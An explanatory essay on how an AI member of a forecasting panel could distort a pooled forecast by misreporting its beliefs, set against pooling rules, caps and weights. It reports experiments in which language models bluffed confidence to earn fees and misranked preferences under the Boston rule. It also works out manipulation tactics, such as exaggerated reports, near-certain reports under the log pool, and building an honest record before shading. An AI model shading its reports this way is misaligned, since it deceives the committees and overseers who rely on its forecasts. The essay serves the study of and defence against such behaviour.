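# How an AI adviser can shift a group forecast by misreporting its beliefs

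## A group forecast with an AI among the experts

A group forecast is one number that combines the separate forecasts of several people, usually their average or median. Finance, public health and climate policy all use forecasts stated as probabilities. The usual alternative is to state forecasts in words, which can't be averaged and are often vague. Harvard Kennedy School (2026) quotes Philip Tetlock, who has studied forecasters for decades, on experts' tendency to use phrases like "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from a 20 to an 80 percent chance.

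Forecasting groups now include AI systems. Most are large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with a news search attached. Pooling forecasts with them raises an old problem again, because a member who knows how the group will combine the numbers can submit one it doesn't believe in order to move the result. A forecaster's belief is the probability it holds before considering what stating it will achieve, and its report is the number it submits. The aggregate is the single forecast that some rule computes from all the reports.

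### Why groups pool, and by what rule

In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton described a contest at an English agricultural fair where around 800 people had guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198, an error of 0.75 percent, far smaller than the average guesser's. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, use the case as their model of what pooling can do. Some people guess high and others low, so much of the error cancels.

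Suppose eight people and one AI each give a probability that a strike will close a certain port this year. The people report 10, 12, 15, 20, 24, 29, 35 and 41 percent. The AI believes the probability is 30 percent and, for now, reports that. The calculations that follow all use these invented figures. Four common rules for combining the reports give slightly different answers. In the formulas, r₁ to rₙ are the reports of n members.

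| Rule | Formula | Calculation for the panel | Aggregate with the AI | Eight humans alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rule | (r₁ + … + rₙ) / n | 216 / 9 | 24.0 | 23.3 |
| Log pool | L = average of ln(r / (1 − r)); aggregate = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)) | L = −11.19 / 9 = −1.243 | 22.4 | 21.5 |
| Trimmed mean | drop the k highest and k lowest, then divide the sum of the rest by n − 2k | k = 1: 165 / 7 | 23.6 | 22.5 |
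| Median rule | the middle report in ascending order | fifth of nine | 24 | 22 |

The mean rule, also called the linear pool, can weight members unequally, as long as the weights add up to one. With an even number of members there is no single middle report, so the median rule needs a convention. The 22 in the last column is the midpoint between the two middle reports, 20 and 24.

Dietrich and List describe the mean as the number with the smallest total squared distance from the reports, and the median as the number with the smallest total absolute distance. Squaring gives distant reports a strong influence on the mean, so a few guesses of a million pounds would have ruined Galton's average without changing his median. There is also a democratic argument for the median, since a majority of the panel thinks it is not too high and a majority thinks it is not too low. Here five of the nine report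 24 or less and five report 24 or more.

The log pool converts each probability to odds, the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it does not. It then averages the logarithms of the odds and converts the result back to a probability. It differs most from the mean when forecasts are near zero. Two forecasts of 1 and 50 percent have a mean of 25.5 percent but a log pool of 9.1 percent, because 1 percent is very far from 50 percent on the log-odds scale. As Dietrich and List point out about averaging in general, the result depends on the scale, so averaging makes sense only where the choice of scale is not arbitrary. The median avoids this problem, at least for an odd number of members, because the order of the reports is the same on either scale.

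The squared error of the mean always equals the average squared error of the members minus the variance of their reports. If the port stays open, the ideal forecast was 0, and the mean forecast of 0.24 has a squared error of 0.0576. That equals the nine members' average squared error, 0.0677, minus the variance of their reports, 0.0101. The mean therefore always does at least as well as the average member, and for a given average error, it does better the more the members disagree. But it often doesn't beat the best member.

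When questions are linked, the group's median estimates can also contradict each other. In an example from Dietrich and List, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP. Each expert's estimates are consistent, but multiplying the medians for the first two quantities gives a GDP of 2,756 billion euros, while the median GDP estimate is 2,900 billion. This problem doesn't arise with a single yes-or-no question, like the one about the port.

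### How good the AI member is

Metaculus is an online platform, founded in 2015, where people post probabilities on questions with a definite answer and a date. Its seasonal contest, the Metaculus Cup, is open to both people and programs. In the Summer 2025 Cup, a bot built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a news search service came 37th of 551 (Metaculus, 2026). *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that only a year later, in late August, AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Summer 2026 Cup, which was still running. In September, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that an AI had won the Cup for the first time.

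A Cup win is weaker evidence than it sounds, because points add up across questions and a program can answer all of them. Only 51 of those 551 entrants answered more than three quarters. De Neufville likens such results to exhibition matches, though he works with one of the AI forecasting companies and has no obvious reason to play them down.

The stricter test puts ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots on the same questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, statistically indistinguishable from a tie (p = 0.935). They had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still finished above every bot. Wilson also scored a team of all 274 bots, which trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. Weak members lower a pool's accuracy, so who selects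 the panel matters as much as the pooling rule.

Results on ForecastBench, a separate benchmark, suggest the same. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* places several AI systems level with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has had to extrapolate since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim, arguing that language models have not equalled superforecasters in the firm's client work. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and concedes that its sample is small. It also cites Metaculus contests that professional forecasters won by a large margin, but that margin had disappeared by 2026.

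The strongest systems are mostly specialised products. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind them. A committee that consults an ordinary chatbot is therefore probably getting forecasts slightly worse than those of the best humans, and one that buys a specialist forecaster is getting forecasts roughly as good as theirs. Either way, the other members have a reason to take an odd-looking number from the AI seriously, because it may well reflect information they don't have.

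### Where AI and human forecasts already mix

Metaculus publishes a "community prediction" for each question. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) describes it as a recency-weighted median, which gives newer reports more weight and takes the value that splits the total weight in half. If the AI on the port panel had the newest report and it counted three times as much as anyone else's, the weighted median would be 29 instead of 24, even though no one had changed their forecast. Metaculus also treats the community prediction as a forecaster in its own right. For the Fall 2026 Cup, it matched the community prediction against a guest forecaster, Kiko Llaneras, with an extra $2,500 in prizes if the community wins (Metaculus, 2026).

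Any platform that hosts bots has to decide whether to count their reports in the group forecast it publishes. A bot can shift that forecast directly if its reports count, and can still shift it through the people who consult the bot if they don't. Even the professional forecasters on Metaculus use language models.

The clearest documented case of pooling an AI's forecasts with human judgment comes from finance. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues at Bridgewater AIA Labs (2025) tested their system on 1,610 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price serves as a joint forecast. The AI alone did slightly worse than the market, but a combination of the two did better than the market alone. A member less accurate than the group can therefore still improve the group's forecast if it makes different mistakes, which is the best argument for including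 an AI even when it is not the top forecaster.

AI systems also pool forecasts internally. In the Fall 2025 bot tournament, Metaculus found that 86 percent of the winners combined several forecasts into one. Alur and colleagues run several AI agents that search and forecast separately, and they found a plain average of such forecasts hard to beat. When they asked a language model to read all the forecasts and settle on a figure, the result was substantially less accurate than the average because the model gave too much weight to outliers. They got better results from a supervisor that looks for points of disagreement and runs new searches to resolve them. If a committee uses a chatbot that overweights outliers to sum up its members' views, a member can easily shift the result by reporting an extreme number. This flaw is probably not universal, since the top system on ForecastBench also uses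 a language model to settle on the final forecast.

Adding more AIs is a poor substitute for adding more people. Spiro had three models from different companies forecast 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. For n equally accurate forecasters whose errors have correlation c, the error variance of their mean forecast is (1 + (n − 1)c) / n times that of one forecaster. For three models with a correlation of 0.77, this factor is 0.85, so averaging them removes only 15 percent of the error variance. At a correlation of 0.2, which is within the range Spiro cites for human crowds, averaging three forecasters would remove 53 percent.

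The contrast is probably too stark. Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, and every forecaster faces the same outcome, so errors would be somewhat correlated even between people who had thought independently. The models, which included GPT-4o, are also old by now. But the direction is plausible, given how much training text the companies have in common, so a panel with three AI members may have counted nearly the same opinion three times.

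### What the AI might want from the aggregate

Someone contributing to a group forecast may misstate a number because of a conviction motive or a stake motive. Suppose four friends agree to average their guesses of how long the drive to the airport takes. Three say 60 minutes. The fourth believes it takes 70, but sees that an honest answer would bring the average to only 62.5, so she says 100, which brings it to 70. She has a conviction motive because she wants the average to match her own belief. A salesman whose bonus depends on beating the team's sales forecast has a stake motive because he wants the forecast to be low, whatever he believes about next year's sales.

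The friend and the salesman are both shading, which means deliberately reporting a number different from their belief to gain by it. The friend stops at a target because overshooting it would defeat her purpose, while the salesman has no target and is held back only by the risk of looking ridiculous or getting caught.

Either motive could apply to the AI on the port panel. Saying that an AI wants a result is shorthand for saying that its reports vary as they would if it were pursuing that result, whether because of its training or its instructions. Under the conviction motive, the AI wants the aggregate to be 30. An honest report leaves the mean at 24.0, six points short, so the AI has a reason to report more than 30. If the AI came from a company that sells insurance against strikes, it might have a stake in a high forecast. It would then also push the mean up, but would have no reason to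 stop at 30.

The conviction motive can do harm even when the AI is as good a forecaster as anyone in the group. Pulling the aggregate toward the AI's belief improves the forecast if that belief is the best number available, but the Bridgewater result suggests caution. There, the combination beat the market and the market beat the AI, so an AI that pulled the combined figure all the way to its own belief would have made it worse. Whatever the accuracy, the group also thinks it has nine opinions when the aggregate reflects only the AI's, because the AI's report corrects for the other eight.

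The AI's reach is how far it can move the group forecast, measured as the distance between the lowest and highest aggregates it can produce while the other reports stay fixed. It depends heavily on the pooling rule. A misreport may also be hard to detect. If the AI on this panel believed 30 percent but reported 45, its report would be only four points above that of a human who honestly said 41.

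## What counts as misreporting, and whether AI systems do it

An AI that reports 45 percent on the port panel may be shading, but there are more ordinary explanations. It may have misread a news story and believe the chance is 45 percent. It may overestimate the chance of strikes in general, or have seen a colleague's forecast of 41 percent and moved towards it. None of these is shading, because the AI isn't misstating its belief to gain something.

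### Error, calibration, copying and correction

An honest error is an accurate report of a wrong belief. Poor calibration is a persistent form of honest error. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events it puts at 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time. Alur and colleagues found that language models' forecasts were often too close to 50 percent, so that an event with a true probability of 85 percent might get a forecast of 60 percent. A forecaster with this bias repeatedly harms the aggregate, but it would give the same forecast to anyone, whether or not a committee was about to average it. This suggests testing for shading by keeping the evidence fixed, changing what the report will achieve, and seeing whether the forecast changes.

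Copying is harder to classify. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) distinguishes reports that are too extreme or too mild from reports that drift towards the previous speaker's, regardless of the evidence. A forecaster who treats a colleague's 41 as evidence has changed its belief, so its new report is honest. A forecaster who moves only to avoid standing out has kept its belief and misreported it, which is shading if fitting in brings some reward. A language model may also drift towards the last number it saw with nothing to gain, which is copying but not shading. Copying draws reports together, whereas the friend who said 100 minutes to raise the average was pushing her report away from the others, a kind of shading called exaggeration.

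Some deliberate adjustments aren't shading. Averages of forecasts tend to be too close to 50 percent, because each member hedges towards 50 for lack of information that other members have, and averaging doesn't remove this hedging. Alur and colleagues therefore put their pooled forecast through Platt scaling, a formula that multiplies the log odds by one constant, adds another and converts the result back to a probability. With an invented multiplier of 1.5 and nothing added, the port panel's 24 percent would become 15 percent. This isn't misreporting, because the correction is part of the pooling rule and applies to every member alike.

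But if the AI privately applies the same multiplier to its own 30 and submits 22, it is shading, even if it means well, because it has misstated its belief to get an aggregate it considers better. The other members would take the 22 for its actual belief, and if the committee then corrected the average as well, the AI's number would be corrected twice.

Wang (2026), in *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated*, extends the idea of strategy further, to ordinary statistical classifiers such as those that flag fraudulent card payments. Wang argues that when the classifiers' beliefs are correlated, the report that gives each classifier the best accuracy score differs from its belief, and calls this strategic in the game-theoretic sense, with no intent to mislead. But that report is the classifier's best estimate of the outcome given what it knows, which is what "belief"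 means here. The gap arises because Wang also assumes that the average of the beliefs is the true probability. Pooling such reports may still give a poor forecast, but the classifiers are not misreporting their beliefs.

### Three borderline cases

Suppose people rating an AI's answers preferred the confident ones, and the company trained it on their ratings. It now says 90 percent about events that happen 70 percent of the time. If it does this regardless of the stakes, it is poorly calibrated, and a committee with a record of its forecasts can correct for that. But training could also produce a system that internally estimates 70 percent and reports 90 percent. That would be shading, even though nobody decided on it. For a machine, "deliberate" need only mean that the gap between estimate and report exists because of what the report achieves, in training or in use. Finding such a gap takes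 tests that expose the hidden estimate, since the reports alone look the same in both cases.

Suppose an insurer tells its AI to lean high, and the AI answers 45 when it would otherwise have answered 30. The committee has received a report shaded because of the insurer's stake in the forecast. The effect on the average is the same whether the AI or the insurer is to blame, so it seems best to treat the AI and its instructions as one member of the committee. An instruction like "Give heavy weight to what the unions say" is less clear-cut, because it changes how the AI reads the evidence and the insurer might sincerely think it good advice. It helps to ask whether the insurer would give the same advice if it had no financial stake in the forecast.

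An AI might also shade its forecast openly, announcing that it believes 30 but is submitting 45 because it thinks the rest of the panel is too low. Nobody is deceived, but the mean still rises from 24.0 to 25.7, as it would have if the AI had kept quiet. The announcement helps only if someone on the committee has the authority to put the 30 into the formula instead.

### What an AI's belief can mean

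All these distinctions assume that a forecaster has a belief separate from its report, which seems obvious enough for people. But a language model writes a probability the same way it writes any other text, and may give a different one when asked again. Alur and colleagues describe individual forecasting runs as unstable. It therefore isn't clear that a model always has a single probability in mind that its report could misstate.

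Experimenters get around this problem with two working definitions. The first treats a probability given in the prompt as the model's belief. If the prompt puts the chance of success at 15 percent and the model reports 85 percent, that counts as misreporting. The drawback is that a forecaster advising a real committee has to work out the probability itself.

The other working definition is the model's answer when nothing depends on it. The experimenter asks a question plainly, asks it again with something at stake, and treats the difference as shading. This works with real questions, but it has several weak points:

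- Training may already have distorted the plain answer, so the method can miss the AI that always sounds confident.
- Numbers move a little on any second asking. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, allow for this by also asking again in neutral terms and measuring the effect of incentives against that repeat.
- Mentioning a reward may change how the model works on the question, and so change the belief along with the report.

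### The Confidence Game

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) is the fullest study of a model with a reason to misreport, and it uses both definitions. It first works out what a rational agent would do and then replaces that agent with a language model.

In their game, a user has a task worth 1 to her. She can do it herself, which always works but takes effort she values at 0.50, or pay an AI agent 0.10 to try. The agent has an 85 percent chance of success on easy tasks and a 15 percent chance on hard ones. It knows which kind it faces, reports either 85 or 15, and keeps the fee even if it fails. After the fee, delegating an easy task is worth 0.75 to the user on average and delegating a hard one 0.05, compared with 0.50 for doing the work herself. She should therefore delegate only when she thinks the chance of success is above 60 percent.

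She doesn't know whether her agent is honest and always reports the truth, or strategic and reports whatever earns it the most in fees. She also doesn't know whether it has high ability, meaning that 80 percent of its tasks are easy, or low ability, meaning that 20 percent are. She starts with a probability that it is honest and a probability that it has high ability, and updates both as she learns more. But she finds out whether the agent would have succeeded only if she delegates. The game lasts two rounds, and the agent puts weight δ on the first fee and 1 − δ on the second.

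Honest reporting by everyone can't be an equilibrium, a state in which neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone. If the user expected every agent to be truthful, she would take a report of 85 to mean an easy task and blame any failure on bad luck. A strategic agent with a hard task could then claim 85, collect the fee and fail without harming its reputation. In the last round, the agent has no future fee to protect.

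She may still have reason to delegate. Suppose she gives even odds on honesty and on ability, and assumes that strategic agents always claim 85. Two thirds of reports of 85 still come from easy tasks, so the chance of success after a high report is 62 percent, just high enough for her to delegate. If the agent then fails, her probability that it is honest falls to 13 percent, from 50 percent at the start, and she stops delegating.

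For an agent with such a fragile reputation, bluffing on a hard task earns δ times the fee now and, with probability 0.85, costs 1 − δ times the fee later. Bluffing every time is therefore worthwhile if δ is greater than 0.85(1 − δ), that is, above 0.46. A more patient agent bluffs on only some of its hard tasks. It can't stop altogether, because the user would then go back to blaming failures on bad luck, and bluffing would again carry no penalty. If the user trusts the agent enough to forgive a failure, the agent bluffs every time, however patient it is. In a small remaining set of cases, the user would stop trusting the agent after a high report even if it succeeded, so bluffing every time is worthwhile only if δ is above 0.5.

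An agent that under-reports, by saying 15 on an easy task, normally loses the fee, but a user who turns it down never sees it fail. The agent gains from under-reporting only if the user trusts a low report at least as much as a high one. Honest agents report 85 on every easy task, which keeps the high report meaningful, so under-reporting requires the user to think the agent is more likely strategic than honest. In equilibria with under-reporting, the strategic agent reports 15 on all its easy tasks and 85 on some of its hard ones, and the user in effect treats a low report as the sign of an easy task.

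Arghal and colleagues then gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI released in 2025 for anyone to download and run. The prompt included the rules and payoffs, the user's current opinion of the agent, and the true chance of success. It also labelled the model "STRATEGIC" and stated that such an agent's signal need not match the truth. Before choosing a report, the model had to write down the expected payoff from each one in each round. The test covered 100 combinations of the user's opinions and δ and produced 3,999 usable answers.

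The model claimed an 85 percent chance on 56 percent of the tasks where the prompt had given it a 15 percent chance. On easy tasks it reported the truth 98.3 percent of the time, so the theory of under-reporting went largely untested. Its bluffing also depended on the incentive. Where the user would act on a high report, the bluffing rate hardly changed while δ was low, then rose by 12 to 16 percentage points when δ reached 0.65 and the first fee mattered more. The evidence about each task stayed the same, so the change in reporting meets the practical test for shading.

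At that highest δ, an agent with a trusting user should in theory always bluff, and the model did so 72 percent of the time. It probably fell short because it predicted the user poorly, rather than because it had scruples. When the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model estimated the chance at only 68 percent on average. It also expected less than half of the next fee when that fee was safe. When the payoffs it had written down favoured one report, it chose that report 95 percent of the time, so a model that predicted the user better might well have bluffed more.

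The 56 percent figure also depends on the prompt's wording. Arghal and colleagues ran five versions of the prompt on the same cases, and the bluffing rate ranged from 56 to 86 percent. Their main results use the version with the lowest rate. They discarded a sixth version, which left out the user's aims, because it often led the model to assume that a dishonest agent must say the opposite of the truth. The finding that over-reporting is frequent is therefore better supported than any particular rate.

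#### What the misreports cost

To estimate how much this behaviour harms users, Arghal and colleagues calculated how much a user would gain from a fully honest agent compared with having no agent. If the agent gave the measured reports instead of honest ones, a user who took every report at face value would lose 68 percent of that gain, averaged over the cases. No people took part, so the calculation uses an idealised user. It also assumes that strategic agents always bluff in the second round.

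About 71 percent of the loss would remain even for a user who knew exactly how often the agent bluffed and which agents she was likely to meet. She could discount a report of 85, but she couldn't tell which reports of 85 were true. Similarly, a committee can give less weight to an AI that shades its reports, but that won't restore the difference between two questions on which the AI held different beliefs and reported the same number.

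More capable agents do less damage, but still some. If every agent were strategic and had low ability, a trusting user would lose 562 percent of the potential gain, leaving her far worse off than with no agent. If they all had high ability, she would lose 36 percent. She would break even if 64 percent of the agents had high ability. These figures probably overstate the harm from low-ability agents, because they are calculated as if both types bluff equally often. In a smaller test, the model bluffed 11 percentage points less often when the prompt described it as having low ability.

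#### Real questions

In the second experiment, the model was no longer told its chances. Gpt-oss-120b answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and stated its confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, once when asked plainly and once inside the game. The data cover 1,088 pairs of answers to 478 different questions.

| | Asked plainly | Asked inside the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
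| Answers that were correct | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Average confidence when right minus average when wrong | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Accuracy when stated confidence was at least 90% | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The model was overconfident before any game began, and the gap between its confidence and accuracy doubled during the game. Most of the increase came from less accurate answers, and only about 3.5 points came from higher reported confidence. Arghal and colleagues could not establish why accuracy fell. Padding the plain prompt with neutral text to the length of the game prompt did not lower accuracy. The game seems to have changed how the model handled the questions, so its answer to the plain prompt is an imperfect measure of what it believed when it reported.

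The misreporting is clearer on questions the model had doubts about. When its plain confidence was below 60 percent, it reported 60 percent or more inside the game 65 percent of the time. Some of these increases would occur whenever the questions were asked again, because questions selected for a low first answer tend to get a higher one the second time. That effect does not as easily explain why the reports became less informative. Inside the game, the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers was half as large, and 56 percent of all reports were exactly 100 percent. Such reports add little to a pooled forecast because the model is nearly as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

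### Auctions, where honesty pays best

The Confidence Game rewards misreporting, but economists have also designed rules that don't, and several experiments in 2026 tried them on language models. Under these rules, called strategyproof, nobody can get a result they prefer by misstating what they want. The standard example is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Your bid affects whether you win but not what you pay if you do, so bidding less than the item is worth to you can only make you miss a purchase you'd have been glad to make.

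Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, ran this auction with groups of three language-model bidders, each with a private value between 0 and 49 dollars. They compared it with a version in which the price rises and each bidder keeps deciding whether to stay in. If everyone plays well, both versions give the item to the same bidder at essentially the same price.

| Model | Average bid minus true value, sealed bids | The same, climbing price |
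|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

All four models bid too low when bids were sealed, whereas people in such experiments tend to bid too high. These low bids are better described as mistakes than as "shading", the term economists often use, because they could not benefit the bidder and they shrank when the format made the safe choice easier to see. Laying out the possible payoffs in the prompt also roughly halved the errors, but advice to think about the opponents' beliefs made play worse overall. Zhu and colleagues chose older models that still made enough mistakes to study, and found that more capable ones already bid close to truthfully.

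A smaller experiment shows how much the choice of model can matter. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran a second-price auction 30 times with each of two Llama models. The bidder with the highest value should have bid 90. The newer Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 every time, and Llama 3.1 8B did so once. The older model's errors look like noise rather than dishonesty, because its bids ranged from 75 to 100 but missed by less than 1 on average, with no strong lean in either direction. In an early run, Llama 4 Scout looked less truthful than it was because the experimenters' software picked the wrong number out of its answers. They found the fault and ran the test again.

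### Matching, where the rule decides

The most informative comparison uses rules for assigning people to places, such as pupils to schools. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash lists of preferences and asked them to submit rankings under five rules. Each market had five applicants and five places, and every agent knew everyone's true preferences. The researchers explained each rule in the prompts but did not say whether submitting an honest ranking was the best strategy.

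Under deferred acceptance, a school provisionally holds its best applicant and can drop that applicant if a better one applies later. Ranking a long shot first doesn't hurt an applicant's chances at other schools, so an honest ranking is always safe. Under the Boston rule, which that city's schools once used, each acceptance is final. An applicant rejected by a popular first choice may find the second choice already full, and so can do better by ranking a safer school first.

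The models responded to this difference between the rules. In the two sets of preferences that best allow comparison with people, they ranked honestly 95 percent of the time under deferred acceptance, against about 55 percent for human subjects. Under the Boston rule, misreporting was common, and the models that misreported often got a place they preferred. This is good evidence that a language model can shade its reports without a prompt that calls it strategic, because the prompt supplied the preferences and the models misreported far less where it didn't help them. However, the evidence concerns rankings rather than probabilities, and the agents knew everyone's preferences, which made it unusually easy to work out which lie would benefit them.

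Under a modified version of deferred acceptance, which sometimes rewards a misreport, the models were honest 87 percent of the time and people about 70 percent, but the models' misreports often left them worse off. Hoshino and colleagues couldn't tell whether those models had misunderstood the rule or overthought their strategy. Gemini was honest only about 70 to 90 percent of the time under top trading cycles, a strategyproof rule in which applicants swap the priorities they hold at different schools. Calling the places jobs instead of schools or nurseries lowered average honesty by about four points.

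More capable models should make fewer mistakes like those in the auctions, but they should also be better at spotting when misreporting would benefit them, as it can under the Boston rule. A model that is truthful under a strategyproof rule has therefore shown that it understands its interests, which gives little reassurance that it would be truthful under a rule that rewards misreporting.

### From the laboratory to the committee

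No published experiment seems to have tested whether an AI will distort a forecast that a panel is going to pool. Zhou and colleagues came closest. They studied groups of six language-model agents, which raised their stated confidence when a coordinator used it to select whose contributions to accept. But the coordinator chose between the agents and did not average their reports. In *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), groups of models play a coordination game in which false reports circulate, but the experimenters' software creates those reports after the models have answered. The experiment can therefore show how models react to false information, but not whether they would choose to send it.

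The missing experiment would not be hard to run. It could give a model the eight human forecasts on the port, assign it a belief of 30 percent, and tell it whether the committee will use the mean or the median. One version would offer a reward for a high aggregate, another would ask for an aggregate close to 30 percent, and a neutral version would ask only for a forecast. If the model's report changed with the reward and the pooling rule while its belief stayed at 30 percent, the model would be shading its report in the sense that matters here.

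Until someone runs it, the existing results support some conclusions about deployed systems better than others. They show that a language model can follow the rules of such a game, recognize that a false report would be to its advantage, and submit one. This matters for the insurer that wants a high forecast, because it could write the incentive into a prompt that the committee never sees. Arghal and colleagues point out that a provider could use hidden instructions this way.

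The results are much weaker evidence about a system whose owner has given it no such instructions. A prompt that names a fee and calls the model strategic nearly gives it permission to lie. Without that prompt, any motive to misreport would have to come from training or from something else in the model's task. Arghal and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on human feedback led models to flatter or manipulate users, so a model could have an unintended stake in being believed. But nobody has measured how that would affect a pooled forecast, and it would be a mistake to expect deployed systems to bluff at the reported 56 percent rate.

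There is also almost no evidence about the conviction motive. The agents in these experiments stood to gain a fee, an item, a place or the coordinator's attention. But an owner could accidentally create a conviction motive by telling a confident AI to make the committee's forecast as accurate as possible.

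## How far one report moves an average

Whatever the AI's motive, how far it can move the group forecast depends on the pooling rule, the size of the panel and, under some rules, how much the other members disagree. In the examples that follow, the eight human reports on the port stay at 10, 12, 15, 20, 24, 29, 35 and 41 percent, and only the AI's report changes.

### The mean rule

Let w be the AI's weight, r its report and m the average of the other members' reports. The aggregate is then

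w × r + (1 − w) × m

The AI controls only the first term. Moving r from the bottom of the scale to the top changes the aggregate by w times the width of the scale, whatever the other members have reported. In the port panel, w is 1/9 and the scale runs from 0 to 100, so the AI can move the aggregate by at most 100/9, or 11.1 points. A report of 0 gives an aggregate of 20.7, and a report of 100 gives 31.8.

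If the AI honestly reports 30, the aggregate is 24.0. By misreporting, it can raise the aggregate by up to 7.8 points but lower it by only 3.3. An insurer that wants a high forecast therefore has more to gain from this AI than a port operator that wants a low one.

To find the report that an AI with the conviction motive needs, set the formula equal to its belief, b, and solve for r:

r = b + ((1 − w) / w) × (b − m)

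The humans' forecasts average 23.25 and the AI believes 30, a gap of 6.75 points. With nine equally weighted members, (1 − w) / w is 8, so the AI has to report a number 8 × 6.75 = 54 points above its belief. It reports 84, which makes the group mean exactly 30.

The AI can make the average match its belief only if that belief is between 20.7 and 31.8. An AI that believed 40 would report 100, which would raise the average only to 31.8. In a larger panel, each report moves the average less, so the AI can reach a narrower range of averages and has to exaggerate more. With 19 humans who also averaged 23.25, an AI that believed 30 would need to report 158 percent to bring the average to 30. Reporting the maximum of 100 would bring it only to 27.1.

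One report can move an average of probabilities only so far because probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. Estimates of a journey time or a death toll have no such upper limit, so one member can raise the group's mean as high as it likes. A report extreme enough to do this would look absurd, but the group will notice only if someone checks the individual reports.

### The log pool

The log pool lacks this protection because log odds are unbounded. A probability of 99 percent has log odds of 4.6, a probability of 99.9 percent has log odds of 6.9, and each additional nine adds about 2.3.

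| AI's report (%) | Log odds of the report | Aggregate, mean rule | Aggregate, log pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −0.85 | 24.0 | 22.4 |
| 84 | 1.66 | 30.0 | 27.6 |
| 99 | 4.60 | 31.7 | 34.6 |
| 99.9 | 6.91 | 31.8 | 40.6 |
| 99.99 | 9.21 | 31.8 | 46.9 |
| 100 | infinite | 31.8 | 100 |

Raising the AI's report from 99.9 to 99.99 percent changes it by less than a tenth of a point but moves the log pool by more than six points. Each extra nine multiplies the AI's reported odds by about ten. With a weight of 1/9, that multiplies the odds of the log pool by the ninth root of ten, about 1.29. A report of exactly 100 percent makes the average log odds infinite and the log pool 100 percent, even though no human on the panel reported more than 41 percent. A report of 0 likewise forces the log pool to 0. If one member reports 0 and another reports 100, the log pool is undefined.

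In this panel, moderate misreports move the log pool less than they move the mean, and only extreme reports make the log pool riskier. To get an aggregate of 30, an AI has to report 93.8 under the log pool, compared with 84 under the mean.

The log pool's strong response to near-certain reports can be useful. Suppose the AI has just read the union's official announcement of a strike that closes the port, and honestly puts the chance at 99.99 percent. The mean rule would hold the group forecast at 31.8 percent, which is far too low given the announcement. Under the log pool, a near-certain report moves the forecast as though near-conclusive evidence supported it, but the report has the same effect when a member has no such evidence and merely writes down the number.

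### Caps on extreme reports

The usual remedy is a cap, which replaces any report beyond a set limit with the limit itself. If reports must lie between c and 1 − c, one member with weight w can shift the pool's log odds by at most 2w × ln((1 − c) / c). For the port panel, this bound gives the following results in percentages.

| Permitted reports (%) | Log pool, lowest to highest | Reach, log pool | Reach, mean rule |
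|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 0 to 100 | 100 | 11.1 |
| 1 to 99 | 16.0 to 34.6 | 18.6 | 10.9 |
| 5 to 95 | 18.6 to 30.5 | 11.9 | 10.0 |
| 10 to 90 | 19.9 to 28.8 | 8.9 | 8.9 |

A cap on reports changes the AI's reach much more under the log pool than under the mean, where it has very little effect. With a cap of 10 to 90, the AI has the same reach under both rules. An AI with the conviction motive can still reach its target of 30 under the 5 to 95 cap, which allows the report of 93.8 it needs, but falls just short under the 10 to 90 cap.

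A cap distorts the reports of honest members who hold extreme beliefs. If everyone on a panel thinks a dam has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing this year, a cap at 1 percent produces a group forecast ten times as high as any of them believes. A cap at 10 percent would be absurd for the dam, but it would leave every human report on the port unchanged, since the lowest is exactly 10 percent. So a committee probably has to choose a cap for each question, ideally before anyone reports.

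The committee could also tie the cap to the other reports by moving any AI report outside the human range to the nearest human number. The AI on the port panel could then in effect submit only a number between 10 and 41, and its reach under the mean rule would fall from 11.1 points to 31/9, or about 3.4. But this would keep the AI from helping when it has found something that all eight humans missed, which is one of the better reasons for having it on the panel.

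### Weights and outward corrections

Many groups give more weight to members with better records. Under the mean rule, a member's reach is proportional to their share of the total weight, so an AI that has earned three times a human's weight has a reach of 27.3 points instead of 11.1. To bring the mean to 30, it now has to report only 48 instead of 84. A report of 48 is seven points above the highest human's, and the group is far less likely to question it than a report of 84.

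Weighting forecasters by accuracy eventually reduces the influence of an AI that shades its reports, because misreports worsen its record. The reduction is slight if the AI shades rarely. A misreport raises the AI's expected squared error by the square of the distance between report and belief. If the AI believes 30% and reports 48%, the increase is 0.18², or about 0.03, which worsens its average score over a hundred questions by 0.0003. An AI could forecast honestly on ninety-nine questions that its owner doesn't care about and use the resulting weight to shift the average on the hundredth.

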